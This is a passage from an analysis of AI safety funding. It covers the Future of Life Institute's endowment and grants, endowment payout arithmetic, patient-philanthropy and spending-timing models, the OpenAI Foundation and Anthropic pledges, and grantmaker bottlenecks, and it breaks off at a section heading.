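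FLI therefore has an endowment in the sense that a large invested fund, controlled by nearly the same people, covers its expenses, but it has no evident legal right to that money. Lightcone's directors could give it all to the Future of Life Foundation instead, although they have little reason to harm an organisation they also run. The filings do not explain why FLI put the money in a separate charity. A common reason is to protect savings from lawsuits against the organisation that does the public work, which would make sense for a group that campaigns against powerful companies.

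### What the gift has paid for

In July 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grant programme funded by Buterin. It came to include fellowships for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers working on technical AI safety, and for doctoral students studying how the US and China govern AI. FLI has paused the fellowships. FLI also ran calls for proposals on narrower subjects, such as the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, the concentration of power through AI, and designs for global institutions to govern AI. The call for institutional designs offered $15,000 per proposal, and Kindora lists two grants of that size, to Metagov and Legal Priorities.

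It is hard to tell how much of the $25 million FLI has paid out because its accounts don't list the fellowships separately. Only one grant on Kindora's list mentions an AI fellowship, and it was for $161,865 to Good Ventures. FLI may have paid its own fellows through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or through universities abroad.

The programme's checks also failed seriously at least once. In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by a far-right online newspaper. Tegmark said FLI had discovered the newspaper's views during checks a few months after making the offer, and had immediately withdrawn it.

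The named grants from FLI and Lightcone between 2021 and 2024 total about $57 million. This excludes the missing 2022 grants, as well as transfers between FLI, Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation.

| Recipient | Total, 2021–2024 | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $33.2M | Mostly the general missions of FLI and its related charities |
| Improve the News Foundation | $16.3M | Tools for finding reliable news |
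| Beneficial AI Foundation | $1.9M | The Future of Life Foundation's mission |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | $1.5M | General support |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance and Wise Ancestors | $1.3M | Conserving biodiversity |
| CAF America | $0.9M | Research at universities and institutes, including on nuclear war |
| Federation of American Scientists | $0.8M | AI's effect on global risks |
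| Ten others | $1.1M | Mostly AI governance and research |

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation received 58% of this money. About $2.5 million of its share was for named projects, including the advocacy group Encode, the Tarbell programme for journalists and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. At least $10 million went into Lightcone's donor-advised fund, and much of the rest probably did too, because FLI and Lightcone described those grants in almost the same words. Outsiders can't easily see who eventually received that money.

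Grants clearly for work on AI total about $5 million, even counting everything the Beneficial AI Foundation received. The donor-advised fund may have paid for much more. But on the public evidence, Buterin's gift funded far less AI safety research in its first four years than one would expect from its size, and more than three times as much went to improving the news as to identifiable AI grants.

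FLI's spending on its own work is easier to trace. The institute spent about $46 million on its programmes and administration from 2021 to 2025, and costs rose quickly towards the end of that period.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | $1.0M | $1.9M | $5.8M |
| Payroll | $2.6M | $3.6M | $5.0M |
| Legal and professional fees | $1.9M | $2.0M | $4.4M |
| Contracts and awards | $0.7M | $1.2M | $2.0M |
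| Travel and events | $0.5M | $0.9M | $1.7M |

Much of this paid for public campaigns. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The developers did not pause, but the letter drew a lot of attention to the subject. In October 2025 a second statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. FLI organised a third statement, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, in March 2026, and more than a million people had signed it by September.

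FLI also lobbied governments. It campaigned for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and the final law does. If FLI made even a small difference to the law, that campaign may be the most valuable thing the gift has paid for. But many other groups and politicians wanted the same change, so it is hard to say how much credit FLI deserves.

FLI has helped start other organisations. The Windfall Trust, which studies how governments should respond to AI's economic effects, began as an FLI project in 2024. Aguirre, FLI's executive director, sits on the boards of seven related non-profits, including Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia and the conservation group Wise Ancestors.

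### The missing grants of 2025

FLI's public grants page lists eight grants for 2025, worth $7.08 million. Its audited accounts for the same year show $26.7 million in grants to charitable organisations. The page therefore leaves out about $19.6 million, nearly three-quarters of the total.

Multi-year grants can't explain much of this gap, though they often cause gaps like it. FLI owed its grantees only $43,000 at the end of 2025, so it had already paid almost all the grants it had recorded. Some of the money might be for awards that FLI announced in earlier years, since it records a conditional grant only once the recipient has largely met the conditions.

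Transfers to related organisations are another possible explanation, given what FLI did in 2022. But the note on related organisations in the 2025 accounts lists no grants from FLI to them, only the $45.2 million from Lightcone and some much smaller debts. Auditors would normally expect such a note to include grants worth millions of dollars.

FLI may also have put money into a donor-advised fund, or left out grants that it considered sensitive or too small to list. No direct evidence supports any of these explanations for the gap. FLI's Form 990 for 2025 should settle most of the question, but the latest return on ProPublica is for 2024.

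The gap modestly affects estimates of the field's funding. For FLI, the estimate of about $600 million for 2025 counts only the $7.1 million on its public page. If all the missing money went to AI safety work that no other funder's figures include, the total would rise to about $617 million, and Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 69% to 66%.

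## How much an endowment can pay out each year

An endowment usually has to last for many years, so it can give away only a small part of its money each year. If a $500 million endowment earns 5% a year after inflation, it can give away $25 million a year forever, about 4% of the roughly $600 million that the whole AI safety field received in 2025. It can give much more each year if its managers are willing to use it up.

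### What $500 million can pay for

A fund of size E that earns a yearly return of r after inflation can spend E × r each year indefinitely without losing purchasing power. A $500 million fund earning 5% after inflation can therefore spend $25 million a year.

A spend-down plan uses the original money as well as the return. Suppose the fund makes the same payment, P, at the end of every year for T years, and then has nothing left. A payment made in ten years' time costs less than P today, because the money set aside for it earns a return in the meantime. The cost today of all the payments has to equal the size of the fund:

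E = P/(1 + r) + P/(1 + r)² + … + P/(1 + r)^T

The right-hand side is a geometric series, which adds up to P × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r. Solving for P gives the yearly payment:

P = E × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

For a ten-year plan at 5%, (1.05)^−10 is about 0.614, so the annual payment is $25 million divided by (1 − 0.614), or about $65 million. As the plan gets longer, the payment falls toward the $25 million a year that the fund could pay forever.

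| Plan for $500 million | Yearly payment | Yearly payment after an immediate 30% loss | Spent in the first ten years | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | $25M | $17.5M | $250M | $500M |
| 20 years | $40M | $28M | $401M | $310M |
| 10 years | $65M | $45M | $648M | Nothing |
| 5 years | $115M | $81M | $577M | Nothing |

All these amounts are in today's money. If the fund pays at the start of each year instead of the end, every payment is about 5% smaller.

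Even the permanent plan pays about six times what Manifund expects the Transformative AI Fund to give in 2026, and more than twenty times what the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in 2025. But none of these payments is large compared with the $409 million that Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. The five-year plan provides a little over a quarter of that amount each year. Matching it every year for ten years would take an endowment of about $3.2 billion, and matching it forever would take $8.2 billion.

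The assumed return matters most for funds that are meant to last. If the return is 3% instead of 5%, the permanent payment drops from $25 million to $15 million, a cut of 40%. The five-year payment drops only from $115 million to $109 million, because most of it comes from the original money.

A 30% market loss at the start would leave $350 million, and payments under every plan would have to fall by 30%. The Future of Life Institute lost nearly that much, 28%, on its investments in 2022. If the managers keep paying the original amounts, the "permanent" fund runs out after about 25 years and the ten-year plan runs out after six and a half. Even with no grants, the fund would take more than seven years at a 5% return to get back to $500 million.

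Later losses do less damage to a fund that is spending down. If the same 30% loss comes halfway through the ten-year plan, the first five payments have already been made and only the last five have to shrink. Many permanent endowments make cuts more gradual by spending a percentage of their average value over the past three years. In the first year after the loss, 5% of that average would be $22.5 million rather than $17.5 million, but the payout would eventually fall by the full amount if prices stayed low.

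### Who has to pay out a minimum

US law requires private foundations to spend a minimum amount each year, but most of the other vehicles that hold money for AI safety have no deadline for spending it.

| Vehicle | Yearly minimum |
|---|---|
| Private foundation | About 5% of the average value of its investments |
| Public charity | None |
| Donor-advised fund | None in federal law, though the host charity may set its own rule |
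| Supporting organisation | None for most; about 3.5% of assets for some kinds, or more if their income is high |
| Money a donor has pledged but not given | None |

A private foundation has until the end of the following year to meet its minimum payout. Grants and the reasonable costs of running the charitable work count towards it. A gift to a donor-advised fund generally counts too, so a foundation can satisfy the law before any money reaches a working charity. A foundation that earns 5% after inflation can meet the minimum indefinitely, while one that earns 3% will slowly shrink.

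In 2021 Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced a bill that would have imposed payout requirements on donor-advised funds, which then held almost $150 billion. It did not become law. The economist Philip Trammell thinks some donors may have a very good reason to hold on to this money, though critics of donor-advised funds see it as charity withheld for no good reason.

### The argument for investing now and giving later

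Trammell developed the case for "patient philanthropy" at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. His argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. **Invested money grows.** According to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, $1,000 invested at 5% a year becomes $17 million after 200 years.
2. **It grows faster than the cost of doing good.** Investors demand a return partly because most people would rather have things sooner. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* gives the example of a 7% return, of which 2% compensates investors for their impatience. The cost of improving someone's life is then rising by only 5% a year. A donor who cares equally about people now and people next year can do 2% more good by waiting a year, and about seven times as much by waiting a century.
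3. **Other donors are less patient.** They will pay for the most urgent work now, so a patient donor's money isn't needed yet.
4. **The fund survives and keeps its purpose.** Nobody seizes it, loses it or turns it to something else.
5. **There will still be good things to fund.** Ideally they will be better than today's, because people will have learned more.

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, turns this into mathematics. For a single funder with nobody else to consider, the best share of the fund to spend each year is

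α = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

Here r is the return, δ is how much less the funder values a benefit for each year it is delayed, and γ is how quickly extra spending within one year loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling a year's budget always adds the same amount of good, however large the budget already is. The formula then reduces to α = δ, so the return doesn't affect the payout. A funder with δ of 0.5% should spend 0.5% of its fund a year, or $2.5 million from $500 million. If γ is 2, which makes large budgets much less efficient, the same funder should spend 2.75%, or almost $14 million. If γ is 1 and δ is zero, there is no best plan, because the funder could always do better by waiting longer.

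Trammell also considers a game between two funders who care about the same cause but differ in patience. In one possible outcome, the impatient funder pays for everything up to a certain date and the patient one pays for everything afterwards. The impatient funder benefits from going first because it can spend freely, knowing that the patient funder will cover the later years. Other outcomes are possible, but this is the only one in which the two funders divide the years so cleanly.

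Donors seem to differ in patience as much as this argument requires. In a survey Trammell cites of donors in the effective altruism community, 44% of the 377 who answered did not discount future benefits, while 10% discounted them by at least 5% a year.

The same model explains why patient donors dislike payout rules. A small, unusually patient fund is most useful after impatient donors have spent their money, but a minimum payout forces it to spend while that money is still plentiful. Trammell finds that as the patient fund's share of the total shrinks, the damage from a minimum payout approaches the damage from losing the whole fund.

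Critics have questioned whether donors need to invest the money themselves before giving it away. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* imagines someone giving $10 billion to poor people, who invest it at 7% a year and have $8.68 trillion a century later. If the recipients would rather spend the money now, they presumably have more pressing needs than their great-grandchildren's wealth. The objection is weaker for AI safety, because a research group that receives money for next year's salaries is not free to invest it in shares. But a group can use a grant to train researchers who then train others, and their number can grow faster than a stock index.

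### Founders Pledge's estimate and its patient fund

Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) tried to quantify the choice between giving now and investing to give later. In its example, a member called Mary wants to do as much good as possible over the very long term with $1 million, which she can give away now or invest for ten years first. The report compares the two options by multiplying three factors: the investment return, the chance that the money would still go to good causes, and the change in how much good a dollar could do.

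They estimated that waiting would do nine times as much good on average, but their 90% range ran from a tenth as much to nearly 40 times as much. They gave waiting a 70% chance of being the better choice, mainly because shares usually rise over ten years. The ninefold average comes from the possibility that researchers would discover far better things to fund. Many of the experts surveyed thought there was a meaningful chance of a more than tenfold improvement.

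The average therefore depends heavily on a few very optimistic scenarios. It also varies by cause: for helping people alive today, where charities already have more evidence, the average was 2.1 and waiting had at most an even chance of being better. AI safety was a young field in 2020, and funders had plenty to learn about it, but it has had six years and a lot of money since then. How much funders can still learn by waiting depends on how much time is left.

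A more basic problem for a $500 million endowment is that Founders Pledge says its advice becomes less valid for budgets above $100 million, because a donor of that size changes how much money the whole field has. Founders Pledge also points out that much of the value of waiting comes from being ready for a rare, exceptional opportunity, and that a reserve of limited size captures most of that value. This is a good argument for at least one funder to keep a reserve, but a much weaker one for every funder to do so.

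Founders Pledge set up such a reserve, the Patient Philanthropy Fund. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* describes it as a special trust within the organisation's UK entity, so the American payout rule does not apply. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* gives the fund's size as $3.25 million, invested at first in a cheap global stock index fund. Trammell sits on the committee that decides when to spend the money.

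The fund makes one small grant a year, mostly to stay in practice. In September 2025 it gave $5,393 to METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. The fund's grants in the two previous years were $2,600 and $2,000. The METR grant was about 0.17% of the fund, while a permanent endowment of the same size earning 5% could pay out about $162,000 a year.

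Founders Pledge plans to make the fund an independent charity after ten years or when it reaches $100 million. Without new donations, the fund would need about 70 years to reach $100 million at a 5% return, so the ten-year limit will almost certainly come first. The managers promise to make large grants when "an extraordinary time, need, or opportunity arises". This condition is vague, so donors have to trust the committee to recognise when it is met. A committee that expects to wait for decades could easily fail to treat the arrival of very powerful AI as extraordinary.

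Founders Pledge also has a fund that spends now, the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. In 2025 alone, it received more than twice as much as the patient fund has accumulated in total.

### The argument for spending before advanced AI arrives

Trammell's formula shows why people who expect powerful AI soon reach the opposite conclusion. A yearly chance that the money will become useless adds to δ, just as impatience does. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that advanced AI arrives and makes the money useless, whether the outcome is good or bad. With γ at 1, a funder who is otherwise perfectly patient should spend 10% of its fund a year, or $50 million from $500 million. With γ at 2, it should spend 7.5%.

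The table for the $500 million fund shows the same thing more crudely. If the money stops being useful after ten years, the fund will have spent $250 million under the permanent plan and left $500 million unused.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much more detailed model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. They assume that one funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI turns out well. The model works like this:

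- The funder divides each year's spending between research and influence over AI developers. Any money left over grows, at 20% a year to begin with and eventually at 8.5%.
- Spending has sharply diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling the influence budget produces 1.15 times as much new influence.
- Old work loses value. Influence fades by half in under three years, as new AI developers appear and others become less important, while research lasts much longer.
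- Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again.
- The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive. Other catastrophes reduce the value of future success by 2% a year.

A computer then searches for the spending plan with the best overall chance of success. The table shows the average share of its capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

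| Even odds of AGI by | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

Ranges appear where the paper gives more than one figure for the same case. If safety is hard, the funder has to spend almost everything quickly when AGI is close. When AGI is decades away, it does better to save until it can afford to spend enough to move up the steep part of the curve.

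At the time, donors were spending at most about 3% of their capital a year on AI risk. Cook and Corlouer compared their plans with spending a fixed 4% of capital a year. In the medium-difficulty case with AGI likely by 2030, their plan improved the result by 39%, enough to raise a 20% chance of success to about 28%. With AGI likely by 2050, the improvement was about 12% in the easy and medium cases and less than 2% in the hard case. At every level of difficulty, the improvement was larger when AGI was expected sooner.

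A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule on AI risk interventions?* (Cook 2022), points the same way. It looks at funders who are almost certain when AGI will arrive but turn out to be wrong. A funder who expected a medium wait and learns that AGI is close can improve its result by 40% by changing its plan, compared with 20% for one who expected AGI soon and learns that the wait will be medium. An unsure funder should probably lean towards spending early, since wrongly assuming that there is plenty of time is the worse mistake.

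These results depend on about 40 inputs, many of them not much better than guesses. Cook says he "spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". In November 2022 he reran the model with a range of values for nearly every input, to find a plan that worked reasonably well across all of them. The best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, so these figures are also rough, but they are far below 35%.

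Spending 5% a year has a different effect in this model than it does for an ordinary endowment. The model's funder can spend 5% and still get much richer because its capital initially grows by about 20% a year, mostly from new donors joining. An endowment with no new donors will not grow that fast. When Cook and Corlouer assumed slower growth, the best spending rate fell but stayed above the growth rate. For an endowment earning 5%, that means spending more than 5% and gradually using up the fund.

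The model leaves out safety research that other people would do anyway, which the authors consider its greatest weakness. It also assumes that no amount of spending can delay AGI. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, one reader thought the 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes was far too high. A lower figure would favour more saving.

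A separate model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assigns some value to money left over after AGI arrives, but still favours faster spending when AGI is closer. It lets donors change their spending only once every ten years, so it is little help to someone who expects AGI within five years.

A reserve can still be useful to a funder who wants to spend quickly. Cook and Corlouer added a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming. Being able to spend 10% of the money in the last six months improved the result by 36%. Surprisingly, this also made it better to spend more beforehand, perhaps because last-minute work builds on earlier work.

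A $500 million fund could keep $50 million in cash or safe bonds for such a moment and spend the other $450 million over ten years. That would pay for about $58 million of grants a year, compared with $65 million with no reserve. This seems better than a permanent endowment for anyone who thinks there is a substantial chance of AGI within ten or fifteen years, provided there are enough good projects to fund.

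The model's history also shows the risk of counting wealth before it turns into cash. The model started from $32.3 billion held by donors sympathetic to effective altruism and assumed that at least $4 billion of this was for AI safety. More than half of the $32.3 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, as Forbes estimated it in early October 2022. The paper came out on 24 October, and FTX collapsed the following month.

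### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is far richer than any other charity that funds AI safety, but most of its wealth is OpenAI shares that it can't yet sell on a stock exchange. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, puts the foundation's wealth at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The article carries a notice that AI wrote it from public information, so it is a weak source, and the valuation is nearly a year old.

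The Foundation's money looks very different at each stage between a share certificate and a grant.

| Stage | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Value of its assets, mostly OpenAI shares | About $167 billion | End of 2025 |
| Commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion | October 2025 |
| Planned investment within a year, all programmes | At least $1 billion | Early 2026 |
| Approved grant agreements, all programmes | Over $750 million | Late September 2026 |
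| Paid out, all programmes | Nearly $200 million | Late September 2026 |
| AI resilience grants it was finalising | Over $130 million | June 2026 |
| AI resilience grants on a public list | None | 1 November 2026 |

If the Foundation could earn and spend 5% of $167 billion, it would give away more than $8 billion a year, about fourteen times what the whole AI safety field received in 2025. The law does not require this payout, because the Foundation has filed its tax returns as a public charity rather than a private foundation. The planned $1 billion is about 0.6% of its assets. Manifund says the Foundation counts approved agreements towards this goal, so it could reach $1 billion with much of the money still unpaid.

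A 30% fall in OpenAI's value would cut the Foundation's assets by about $50 billion, fifty times its planned yearly spending, but it need not affect this year's grants. While the Foundation spends so little of its wealth, its grants depend mainly on what its board and staff decide and on how easily it can sell shares. The valuation would limit grants only if the Foundation tried to spend several per cent of its assets a year.

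*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, divides the $1 billion between life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. It does not say how much each will get or over how many years the $25 billion will be spread. AI resilience includes AI's effects on children and defences against both natural and engineered diseases, so it is not the same as AI safety. The part closest to most people's idea of AI safety is AI model safety, which includes independent testing, industry standards, and basic research on preventing or detecting dangerous behaviour.

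The Foundation's past grants are a poor guide to its plans for safety. 理财随手记 puts the Foundation's grants at about $7.6 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2025. Of the 2025 money, $40.5 million went to 208 American community non-profits, with no restrictions on how they spent it. The article also mentions $1 billion in approved commitments and hundreds of millions of dollars in payments, but it is unclear what period these cover. They may be more recent than the September figures in the table.

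On 1 October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation named 163 non-profits that would share another $50 million (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). They provide community services, run arts organisations or report local news. But a month later the foundation still had not named any recipients of the AI resilience grants it had been finalising in June. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how much of the $130 million is for model safety, or whether the recipients have the money.

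### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's founders and employees could become an even more important source of money for AI safety, because many of them joined the company out of concern about AI risk. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had promised to donate shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company would match these donations.

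Anthropic's recent stock market listing will eventually let these people sell their shares, but founders and staff usually have to wait several months after a listing. Many will also give the money they pledged through donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing it on. Large grants from this source therefore look more likely in 2027 or later than in 2026.

Annual grants may be much smaller than the headline fortune. In a hypothetical case, a founder owns shares worth $10 billion and has pledged 80% of them, or $8 billion. The share price falls by 30% before she can sell, which cuts the pledge to $5.6 billion. If she gives that away over ten years and earns 5% a year on the remaining money, she can give about $725 million a year. If a tenth goes to AI safety, the field receives about $73 million a year. That would still make her one of its largest donors, but it is less than 1%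 of the original $10 billion.

This calculation depends most on the share that goes to AI safety. If she gave half instead of a tenth, the field would receive more than $360 million a year from her alone, not far below what Coefficient gave in 2025. A pledge to give away 80% of one's wealth does not specify that share.

The prospect of this money also affects when smaller funds should spend. Patient philanthropy works best when other donors spend too early and leave little for later. In AI safety, more of the money may come later, since the two largest new sources have barely started to give. Founders Pledge acknowledged in 2020 that a rush of new donors could make later gifts less valuable, even if everyone learned a lot in the meantime. A fund with $5 million or $50 million can probably do more now, while good projects still lack money, than in 2030, when other donors may have billions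 to spend on the same projects.

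## What limits how fast money can be spent well

Donors can increase their giving much faster than the field can train researchers or find people to run organisations. Absorptive capacity is how much more money a field can use before further spending does much less good. Funders tend to call any limit on it a "bottleneck", but the word covers several different problems. On the same day in September 2026, Coefficient Giving named staff time as the main limit on its own work and talented founders as the main limit on the field. Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund, thinks organisations are the scarce resource.

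| Problem | What an observer would see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people to judge grants | Promising proposals wait unread while the funder has money left | More grantmakers, or quicker decisions |
| Too few good projects | Evaluators have read everything and still have money, but the best remaining proposal is far below their usual standard | More founders and managers |
| Each further dollar does less good | Funders keep making grants, but their scores for the last ones fall, or grantees charge more for the same work | Slower spending, or a different kind of project |
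| Too little money | Evaluators approve projects that nobody pays for | More donors |

Outsiders rarely see a funder's queue or its scores, so they have to rely on weaker evidence, such as staff numbers and rejection rates.

### How much money each grantmaker handles

Dividing a funder's expected giving by its staff seems like a simple way to tell whether it has enough grantmakers. The figures below use Manifund's estimates of 2026 giving and full-time AI safety staff.

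| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250M | 3 | $83M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40M | 1 | $40M |
| Lightcone Commons | $45M | 2 | $23M |
| Coefficient Giving | $1bn | 75 | $13M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200M | 18 | $11M |
| BlueDot Impact | $11M | 1 | $11M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64M | 10 | $6M |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4M | 1 | $4M |

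These ratios are a poor measure of workload. Coefficient's 75 staff include a share of its operations, communications and partnerships staff. Counting only the 43 people on teams that focus on AI gives $23 million per person. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's ten staff don't include the evaluators and Speculators who recommend or approve its grants. The OpenAI Foundation's three are only the people it has named publicly, and it is hiring more.

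Grant size affects the pace of spending even more. BlueDot and Longview both come out at $11 million per person, but BlueDot made about 1,250 grants in ten months to reach a total of $9 million. Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million in a single grant.

A low ratio can also mean a fund is short of money. The Transformative AI Fund started with about $1 million, and Lundin thinks it could find good uses for several times as much. If a donor gave it an extra $4 million, its ratio could double without anyone working faster.

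A more useful figure would be how much more money funders could spend well with one more grantmaker. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's recruitment post from May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser estimates that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. He says that without the hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. He was trying to attract applicants, so he had a reason to choose impressive numbers, and colleagues might have made some of those grants anyway.

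Coefficient's behaviour is better evidence that it lacks staff. It closed one of its open calls so that its grantmakers could spend more time creating new organisations. It extended the application deadline for the jobs because too few people had applied, and it often hires fewer people in a round than it planned to.

Yet by mid-October its careers page listed no open roles, probably because it had just finished hiring and needed time to train people. Muehlhauser says generalist grantmakers can come straight from university, but his team can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers. The shortage may therefore be partly of managers. Coefficient may also be partly responsible for the shortage, since another reader of the post claimed that the successful young hires he named had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

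One reader, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found the argument puzzling. He could immediately name five groups he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The fund's temporary evaluators back groups like these after a month or two of investigation. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop doing it.

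Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good group might still lack money:

- It wants other funders besides Coefficient, and their money is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but less per dollar than Coefficient's other options.
- It has recently found a use for more money, and Coefficient can't recheck every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or a larger grant.

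Only the last two are shortages of grantmakers. He added that most of the new staff would work on strategy and on finding founders, which takes far more time per dollar than answering applications.

His reply explains why the gaps exist, but the reader still has a point, because giving more to a well-known group is much easier than creating a new one, and part-time evaluators can do it. Another reader suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant. This would take little effort and would help evaluators avoid groups that Coefficient has good private reasons to doubt.

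Funders could also stop repeating each other's research. *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, a post about a shared platform for applicants and funders, says that every funder has to start its research from scratch. Applicants fill in slightly different forms for each funder, and outsiders can't tell whether a project is fully funded or needs $30,000 to keep running for another quarter.

### What rejected applications reveal

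Figures from grantmaking.ai's first round help to distinguish between weak proposals and a lack of money as reasons applications went unfunded. The round funded 33 of 581 applications with $1 million from Anton Makiievskyi, an average of about $30,300 per grant. According to Manifund, the organisers screened out 143 applications and reviewers endorsed 91.

If all the winners were among the 91 projects a reviewer endorsed, 58 endorsed projects got nothing, only 10% of all applications. About 84% of applications had no endorsement, so a larger budget would not have helped them unless the reviewers had also lowered their standards. But nearly two-thirds of the endorsed projects went unfunded, so money was the main obstacle for good applicants.

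Funding all 58 at the average grant size would have cost about $1.8 million. A single large donor could easily cover that, and it would not noticeably change the field's total. Some of the 58 may have found funding since, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai.

The endorsements show only that reviewers liked the proposals, and the funded projects have had little time to produce results. The organisers said in a retrospective published in August that they had "many ideas for the future", but they had not announced a second round by 1 November.

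Other funders reject a similar proportion of applicants for quite different reasons. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which runs a grants programme for projects of many kinds, funded 42 of 654 applications, a rejection rate of 94%. Its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) explains that some good ideas were rejected because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth, some because of conflicts of interest, and some because the money ran out. Other applications were poor or didn't suit the programme.

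The European AI & Society Fund, which supports civil society groups rather than AI safety research, was limited by its budget. It had €200,000 to give in grants of €30,000, so it could fund only seven of its 159 applicants. The fund's *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call* says it had to turn down many "brilliant and relevant projects".

A funder with money to spare can set its budget according to the quality of the applications. Coefficient Giving did this when it called for applications from organisations that help people into socially valuable careers, in AI and other fields. It planned to give about $5 million, but received 474 applications, many of them better than it expected, and raised the total to about $13 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round also went far over its estimate.

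Rejection rates also depend on how easy it is to apply. A 15-minute form and a popular newsletter can attract hundreds of hopeless applications without changing the number of good ones. Funders would learn more by publishing how much money their evaluators wanted to give but couldn't.

### How funders are responding

Coefficient Giving has tried to get more out of each grantmaker by making decisions faster and grants larger. It says a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved the first $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematical institute 12 days after the first conversation. Most of the grants over $20 million ever made by its catastrophic risk teams date from 2026.

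Coefficient also encourages its best grantees to ask for more, especially for computing power and higher salaries. Epoch AI's $68 million grant is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. Kairos doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six. These examples show that funded groups can grow quickly, but it is too early to tell whether the new staff will be as productive as the existing staff.

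Larger grants save time because a $50 million proposal doesn't take a hundred times as long to investigate as one for $500,000. But mistakes also cost more, and having fewer people approve each grant leaves fewer chances to notice them. Coefficient says it will still refuse many good proposals so it can concentrate on its most important bets.

#### Resolution

Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up mathematical research on alignment. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the money into $108 million that Resolution will definitely receive and $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. About a third of the grant therefore depends on how much money Resolution can use, and Coefficient can reduce that part if Resolution grows slowly. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution will also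 grant part of the money to researchers elsewhere.

The grant funds a team drawn largely from existing groups. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and most of the other founders and first researchers came from that institute's alignment team or from Timaeus, a small research group, according to Resolution. They may achieve much more together, with better pay and more computing power. But their earlier work was useful too, so the field gains less than Resolution's headcount suggests. The alignment team also ran the institute's pooled research fund, so Resolution may have taken experienced grantmakers as well as researchers.

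#### Project Tailwind

Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, its call for founders, because it had not received good applications for many of the organisations it thinks should exist. Muehlhauser's examples include a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains what each of its three sizes of grant is for:

| Stage | Amount | What it pays for |
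|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Testing an idea and building a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launching and expanding an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | An exceptional founding team, or growth by a group with a strong record |

A founder whose idea is going well after three months can apply for seed money without waiting for the first grant to end. Coefficient will pay competitive salaries and says concerns about pay are usually solvable. It also advises people to talk to existing groups first, since a new team inside one may work better than a separate organisation.

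Coefficient Giving says it is recruiting scouts and offering a reward for introductions to successful founders, which suggests it doesn't have enough strong founders. Tailwind is also short of staff time. Coefficient doesn't promise to answer every submission, and it automatically removes those that seem irrelevant or written by AI.

#### The move of career grants to BlueDot

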